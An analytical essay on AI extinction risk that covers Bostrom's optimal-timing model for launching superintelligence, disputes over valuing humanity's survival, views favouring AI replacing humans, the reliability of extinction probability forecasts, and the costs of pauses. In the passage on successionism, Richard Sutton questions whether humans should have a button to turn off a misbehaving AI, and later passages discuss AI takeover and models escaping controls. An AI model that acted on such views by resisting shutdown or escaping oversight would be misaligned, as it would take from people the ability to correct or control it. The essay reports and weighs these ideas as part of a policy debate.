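Bostrom has reached opposite conclusions about delaying technology. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. He finds that people now alive would often gain from a fairly early launch of superintelligence, even if it carried a high risk of extinction.

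### A patient who will die without surgery

Russell compares AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months. The operation could kill them at once, but if it works they gain many healthy years. Bostrom replies to campaigners who warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence that everyone also dies if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

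His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

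(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If success adds only 20 years of ordinary quality, it falls to 33.3%. The economist Charles Jones had already found that people could tolerate much more AI risk if AI also lowered death rates.

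The 97% limit depends heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that everybody receives the treatment. Suppose the farmer in Kenya has only a one in a hundred chance of getting it and otherwise lives her remaining 40 years. By the same arithmetic, she gains only if the risk is below about 25%. The second is that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% annually, which with his formulas lowers the limit to about 44%.

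### When waiting stops being worth it

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best delays for people now alive, without discounting, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
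|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. After 9.4 years it is about 19%, and another year of research would cut it by just under two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing a roughly 81% chance of a very long life, so waiting would lose about as much as it gained. In this model, people now alive therefore do best if the launch goes ahead at that point, with a 19% risk of killing them all.

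Someone who cares mainly about the species would keep waiting. Lowering the risk from 19% to 1% would take about 28 more years, and half of the people alive at the start would die during that time. They would lose everything they stood to gain, but the species would lose little because new people would be born in the meantime.

Discounting also makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once, but with a discount rate of 3% it is to wait 29 years. Many people wouldn't know which discount rate describes them, so they could hardly say which launch date was in their interest.

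Bostrom favours moving quickly until a superintelligent system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they have such a system to study, and much slower progress a year or two later. On this account, a moratorium today would use up people's patience and some of their remaining years before the most valuable research was possible. The plan depends on someone being willing and able to stop at the last moment, when competition may be fiercest.

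He also acknowledges that nobody controls the timing in the way his models suppose, and that an attempt to impose a pause could drive research to less scrupulous developers or turn into a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He left the interests of future generations for later work, which he warns might never get done.

### Eight years left or fifty years left

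An average of 40 years hides a conflict between people of different ages. Suppose a successful launch adds only 20 years to each person's life. Someone with L years left gains if the risk is below 20/(L + 20). That limit is about 71% for a person with 8 years left and about 29% for a person with 50 years left. At a risk of 40%, these two people should vote in opposite ways even though both want to live as long as possible, because the launch would raise the first person's life expectancy from 8 years to 16.8 and lower the second person's from 50 years to 42.

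If success brings 1,400 years of life, the limits become 99% and 96%, and this disagreement almost disappears. But the two people still disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's timing formula implies, given their life expectancies, that the first person would want to launch immediately. The second would want to wait about 11 years, by which time the first would probably be dead. The formula assumes a constant yearly chance of dying, which is unrealistic at any age, so these figures only show which person would want to launch sooner.

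Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should therefore launch sooner still. So the people whom critics of AI companies most want to protect might gain the most from speed, provided that they actually receive the benefits.

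One objection to this conclusion is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and loses little by dying. Bostrom replies that this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients underestimated how much they wanted to live, which is also a reason to be wary of claiming to know what others want without asking them.

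### Children, consent and the world going on

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls a rush towards superintelligence "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He also thinks it measures people's well-being when it should respect their preferences. Häggström expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't think they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, but it seems a good one.

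An enthusiast could answer that such people are confused about their real interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he rejects it when the chance of a longer life comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He is most critical of Bostrom's silence about consent, and thinks that anyone launching superintelligence should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison makes this omission conspicuous, because a surgeon asks the patient first, while launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, including healthy teenagers and people who have refused.

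Häggström's objection that Bostrom ignores people's preferences also applies to some campaigners on Häggström's own side. Those who argue from people's interests without asking what people want are using Bostrom's method, so they can't fault him for it, even if they dislike his answer. They could argue that he has miscalculated people's interests, or they could abandon the method and ask people what they want.

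Other readers objected that people want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom's paper covers part of this objection. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right for living relatives, but people not yet born have no wishes that could cancel anyone else's. Bostrom's argument also leaves out the dismay Scheffler described at the thought of an asteroid destroying the earth after one's own death. That dismay doesn't depend on anyone's life expectancy.

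One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk could be the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the species should think the first is worse, because the 3% who survive the second could have descendants.

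Bostrom answered that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He added that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the killing would leave people with very unequal lives. He also said that the person-affecting view may be part of a sensible view, but that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that nobody can quote the 97% as a reason to launch without first arguing that life expectancy matters more than everything the model omits.

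### People who would accept the end of humanity

Everyone in this dispute so far has wanted people to survive in some sense. Antinatalists think it is wrong, or at least regrettable, to bring new people into existence, and some conclude that humanity should die out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, among groups that have openly called for extinction. The paper mentions these groups when describing a possible future in which more people want to destroy humanity by force, out of vengeance, love of power or a wish to end suffering.

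Someone who hopes that people will voluntarily stop having children has as much reason as anyone to oppose an AI that would kill everyone. Such antinatalists reject the claim that the species ought to continue, but they can accept that everyone alive has an interest in not being killed. Campaigners can speak for them when warning about deaths, but not when mourning the loss of future generations.

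Some religious people reject a different part of the argument, the premise that humanity could go extinct. One reader of Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which announced a survey of philosophers on the subject, objected that humanity will never end if one of the Abrahamic religions is true. Someone who believes this might still fear a war or a dangerous machine, but would not think that either could wipe out humanity.

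A group that matters more to AI policy would accept replacement by machines. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. After one speaker suggested keeping AI as a tool, the organiser told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

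The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, has defended a similar view. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for misbehaving. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But most parents expect to live alongside their children for many years and would object to a child who planned to kill them.

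The guest essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) claims that the greater danger comes from utilitarians at AI companies. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever experiences it. If AIs could get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this view might imply that AIs should have all of them. The essay cites an earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom that considered a compromise giving such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. It also reports the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

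The argument about what total utilitarianism could imply is sound, but the evidence about actual people is weak. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates. The essay relies partly on people's housemates and spouses, which reveal little about what anyone would do, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also proposes that the US government might one day block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies as "insider threats". It would be alarming to give a government that power over people because they lean towards a moral theory. Still, the essay's main worry applies even if nobody wants extinction. Someone who thinks happy AIs are worth a great deal may accept a risk to humans that most humans would refuse.

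The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label for this group is misleading, because many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers, to take over from our biological species. They might call this survival, but Torres counts it as a pro-extinction view. The dispute makes statements of support hard to interpret. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humans.

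An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence existed (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). Amodei has rejected the idea, though Williams doubts his sincerity. The lab employee shares everyone's interest in survival but would accept a future that many campaigners consider a catastrophe, so the shared interest gives those campaigners no authority to speak for him on who should be in charge.

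### How many people think extinction would not be bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. About 78% said it would, and the other 40 people, or 22%, said it would not. Because the sample was small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 16% to 28%. Respondents could answer only "bad" or "not bad", so the 22% may include people who thought extinction would be neutral as well as people who would welcome it. They also weren't asked whether they would mind being killed. Even so, anyone who claims to speak for all of humanity because everyone thinks extinction would be bad is leaving out a sizeable minority.

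Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse. This suggests that some of the 22% were pessimists who might have changed their minds if given a more hopeful forecast. People who think AI could cause extinction also don't always treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that a quarter of American voters thought AI could wipe out humanity but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

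Schubert and colleagues also tested whether people care about the survival of the species as well as the deaths. They described a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one where it kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Only the second step ends the species, so people who choose it regard extinction as uniquely bad.

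Other groups saw altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone. In another, participants read a reminder that survivors could have a long future, and in a third, that this future would be extremely good. The shares who found extinction uniquely bad were:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
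| Catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

In the American sample, the difference between killing and infertility could have been due to chance. But in both countries most people, without prompting, seemed to care more about the deaths than about the loss of the species. A reminder of what humanity might lose changed many answers, so people may care about the species but easily overlook its loss. Campaigners could reasonably respond by talking about the future more often, but they can't assume that people who haven't heard that argument already agree with it.

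The same researchers asked people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. The people most likely to campaign on humanity's behalf therefore differ from the public about why its survival matters. This difference would matter in the choice Bostrom describes. Someone who cares most about the species might accept a delay of several decades to make AI safer, while someone who cares most about the people now alive would have to count how many of them would die during the delay.

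## Whether disputed probabilities can support public demands

In Bostrom's timing model, the best launch date depends heavily on the initial risk, which nobody knows. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable for governments to act on.

They think none of the usual methods would let a forecaster justify a probability about AI to a sceptic, though they don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event.

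### How to justify a probability

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. AI extinction has no comparable reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, since forecasters always have some choice of reference class, but they think AI extinction is much further from any precedent than a country leaving the euro.

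A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested theory of either. Some people have compared the computation an AI would need with what a human brain performs. Even if they are right, the comparison is no evidence about whether humans would lose control.

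That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". People might still trust an unexplained judgement from someone who has usually been right. But a forecaster who was excellent at predicting elections wouldn't convince many people that aliens were about to land. A good record can also hide a habit of exaggerating small risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment.

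### Forecasters F and G

Forecaster F always gives an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. G's fault affects only the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and it lowers G's score by roughly 0.01 points on each. This lowers G's average score over all events by about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck affects individual scores far more. Their variance is about 0.1, so luck shifts the average of N scores by about √(0.1/N). For that shift to be much smaller than the reduction caused by G's fault, N has to be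 on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, N has to be about 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such a fault in practice, because their set-up makes detection harder than it has to be. If forecasters F and G answered the same questions, luck would mostly affect both equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Larger exaggerations are also easier to catch. By their own formula for the logarithmic rule, about 10,000 forecasts would be enough to catch a forecaster who never went below 10%. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a risk is 1% rather than one in a million, but a weaker reason to dismiss estimates of 10% or more. Those estimates still face the other problem, that skill on ordinary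 questions may not carry over to extinction.

The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while overestimating the probability of a rare event brings almost no penalty. A forecaster who thinks the probability is between 0.01% and 1% may sensibly report the upper end.

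Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these estimates do not give governments a legitimate basis for restricting AI development, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, and that only the forecasters could explain these estimates. This argument applies the test of reasonable rejection to probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction.

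They object to policy that relies on a probability estimate, so their objection hardly affects a warning that contains none. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 but call it "admirably blunt" because it gives no estimate.

### The tournament of 2022

The main evidence that these judgements vary so much comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the organisers, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) took part from June to October 2022. The organisers rewarded participants for being accurate and for persuading one another.

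*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

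Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates also depended on wording. When the organisers asked the general public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody knows the probability, but they don't show that the probability is too small to matter. In a population of eight billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

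### Estimates in 2026

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

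| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because losing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction.

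*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several much higher estimates from insiders. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three chose to speak out, so they can't represent their profession. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began, but people who attend an event about AI risk mostly worry about it already.

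Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question that researchers had been asked. The result reflects existing human opinion more than it provides an independent estimate, because the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including these surveys. The researchers' own answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

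### What the speed of AI progress shows

Forecasters can't yet check anyone's extinction estimate, but they can check predictions about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

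AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026.

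The tournament's participants made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had given to the scores language models later achieved on three tests. The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The three results would favour the experts by about 17 to 1 if they were independent, but the same improvements in AI lifted all three scores, so the evidence is much weaker. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, on subjects from pandemics to nuclear war.

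How much recent AI progress should raise a superforecaster's low estimate of extinction risk depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose one of them gave AI a 10% chance of becoming powerful enough to kill everyone this century and, if it did, a 3.8% chance of doing so, for a total risk of 0.38%. If recent progress convinces him that such AI is coming, his estimate should rise tenfold. A colleague who reached the same 0.38% by thinking that powerful AI was 95% likely, but had only a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, would have almost no reason to change her estimate. The panel's 2026 answers suggest that speed matters to many experts, since their estimate for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid.

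There are two reasons for not going further. First, the people in the tournament who were most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so a surprise on those should count about equally against both groups. Second, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Extinction would be an effect of AI, and forecasts of AI's effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Some of the people who raised the alarm also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence, an estimate later revised to about 75%.

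The record does undermine one piece of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, that anyone who used these estimates at all should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. They reasoned that trained generalists usually forecast better than specialists, but the superforecasters haven't done so on AI progress. That removes most of the reason for preferring the superforecasters' extinction estimates, though it doesn't show that the experts' estimates are right.

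In 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that if they thought real parity was that likely by then, they would agree that managing the transition safely should be a global priority. They didn't think so, because the Metaculus question measured only performance in exams. AI has since done original mathematics that no exam contains, which makes their concession more important. Someone persuaded by this that parity is near could support making AI safety a global priority without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

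### Replies on behalf of numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament's data and later for Metaculus, has defended forecasts against Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that those who avoid numbers use words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. She adds that people can use numbers to find out why they disagree. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The worrier had expected the attack and barely changes theirs.

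The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would leave the risk at one in a thousand implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure of one in a million. In a way this helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman's best real example is the war in Ukraine. Before Russia invaded in February 2022, commentators confidently contradicted one another, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before it happened. But forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, and anyone can interpret troops on a border. Hickman makes a good case for asking people for numbers and watching how they change, but she takes no position on which policy the numbers would justify.

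One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a simpler objection, that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. Their essay asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. An argument that nobody can know the risk is 10% also implies that nobody can know it is 0.01%, so hearing that the experts are guessing gives a legislator no reason to think the risk is low.

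More time may not settle the matter. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even perfect reasoners could disagree indefinitely, because any evidence short of a catastrophe fits both a doomed world and a safe one. If a new model finds thousands of security holes, one side concludes that AI is escaping control and the other that governments will finally take the danger seriously. But the essay goes too far in claiming that a thousand safe years would change nothing. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to Christiano's 50% chance of catastrophe over three years and a sceptic's 1%. After three safe years of development at full speed, she should give Christiano's view only about one chance in three. However, she would have to wait out the dangerous period to learn this.

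### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But you have evidence of a star on only one side of the six, so what Lohn calls your *Belief* is 1 in 6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4 in 6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance.

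For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is then the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe, leaving out ignorance. An expert who says 25% might have 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another might have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while the second thinks almost nothing is known about the risk. A politician should respond to them quite differently, but can't tell them apart if both report only "25%".

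Lohn applies this to a later study of 22 people, in which a worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have rated the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%, while the sceptics rated the evidence against it at about 50% and the worried group rated that evidence at almost zero. If so, they would be disagreeing about how good the reasons for feeling safe are. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them. Finding out would have taken two more questions, one about the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and one about the strength of the evidence that it won't.

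The method doesn't make guesses more accurate, as Lohn admits, and combining several experts can give odd results. For example, two independent experts might assign catastrophe a Belief of 15% and 20%. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Plausibility is high for anything nobody has ruled out, including an alien landing. High Plausibility can justify looking into a danger, but it is a poor reason to ban something.

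### What a warning needs and what a restriction needs

Someone giving a warning owes listeners evidence and candour, but not a probability that everyone accepts. A figure can still make the warning clearer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is a legitimate warning, but the figures he gave in November were better because his audience could tell that he meant about a one-in-ten chance in the coming year, rather than nine in ten.

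Anyone who quotes a number should also say what it measures and what it depends on. Williams gives his 70% on the assumption that nobody regulates or slows down, so it is not his estimate if either happens. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. A campaigner who put that figure beside the word "extinction" would mislead people even if every statement were true.

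Justifying restrictions takes more evidence than justifying a hearing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a global halt and supports it partly by citing estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20%. These figures show that worried people aren't a fringe and deserve a hearing, but not that a halt would work. As another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out, a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which can't be learned from a probability of doom alone.

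Legislators can often avoid choosing a probability by working out how high it would have to be to justify a measure. Suppose a law on testing and reporting costs $100 per American and removes a tenth of the risk. At $7 million per life, the value Shulman and Thornley used, the law is worth having if the original risk of death is at least 1 in 7,000. The superforecasters' median is about 27 times that, so at least half of them couldn't reject the law by saying that the danger is too small. Now suppose a ban costs $50,000 per person and removes half of the risk. It is worth having only if the original risk is above about 1.4%. More than three-quarters of the superforecasters would reject it, and most of the AI experts would accept it. The costs are invented and the sums ignore when the deaths would come, but they show that the dispute over probabilities matters much more for some measures than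 for others.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, is too strict because it rules out every precaution whose only benefit is to reduce the risk. A fairer standard is that a restriction should be worth its burden at the lower risk estimates that informed people seriously defend, and that its supporters should have evidence it would work. Light measures can meet this standard now, but a long global halt can't unless its supporters find evidence that leads sceptics to raise their estimates, such as tests in which models repeatedly escape the controls the sceptics were relying on.

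If the danger is as near as Christiano thinks, that evidence may come too late. A legislature may then have to act on an estimate that many reasonable people reject, as governments do when they go to war or close schools in an epidemic. The legislature should say openly that it is making a judgement about the risk, set a date for reviewing the restriction, and state beforehand what evidence would change its decision.

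## Who pays for pauses and compute controls, and what they displace

A legislature that agreed on an estimate of the risk would still have to decide what to give up to reduce it. Officials who work on preventing extinction have less time for other problems, and a law that slows AI also delays any good it would have done.

### Whether extinction should come first

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the day it appeared. Their argument was mostly about timing. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. Executives who signed, they argued, should have shut down their data centres immediately if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. AI was already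 harming people, and the critics wanted governments to deal with that first. They doubted that anyone who neglected present harms would cope with future ones.

Two of their arguments don't depend on timing. They expected a reckless or malicious person using AI to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and sooner. They also thought the rules AI executives were proposing against rogue AI would strengthen the executives' own position.

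The argument from timing was reasonable in May 2023 but is much weaker now. Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and Amodei has asked for a slowdown. By the critics' own standard, people who believe the danger is this close should be demanding drastic action, and some are. The argument about malicious people has lasted better, though it hardly counts against working to prevent extinction. Testing a model's ability to help design a pandemic is useful whether the threat comes from a person or from the model.

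*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe and govern the visible harms, such as job losses and concentrated power. Its reason is that in 60 years of research, nobody has seen AI improve itself in a runaway cycle or strategically pursue goals of its own. But AI was too weak to do either for most of that time, so the lack of examples is poor evidence about much stronger systems.

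### How the public ranks extinction

Most people don't seem to accept the argument, sometimes made by campaigners, that survival must come first because nothing else matters if everyone is dead. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but they considered it one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. People thought the chance would need to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority.

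Someone can badly want to survive her drive to work and still not spend her whole income on a safer car. So a government can't tell from people's shared wish to survive how to rank preventing extinction against funding schools or hospitals.

Reasoned arguments did little to change participants' views of how important prevention was. Schubert and colleagues, by contrast, found that a short reminder of humanity's long future changed many people's answers about how bad extinction would be. A campaigner may therefore persuade people that extinction would be uniquely bad without persuading them to give its prevention higher priority. Raising their estimate of its probability might work better, since anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate of roughly 50%, and thinks a takeover would be as bad as extinction, already puts the risk well above 30%.

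### Whether warnings crowd out other worries

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

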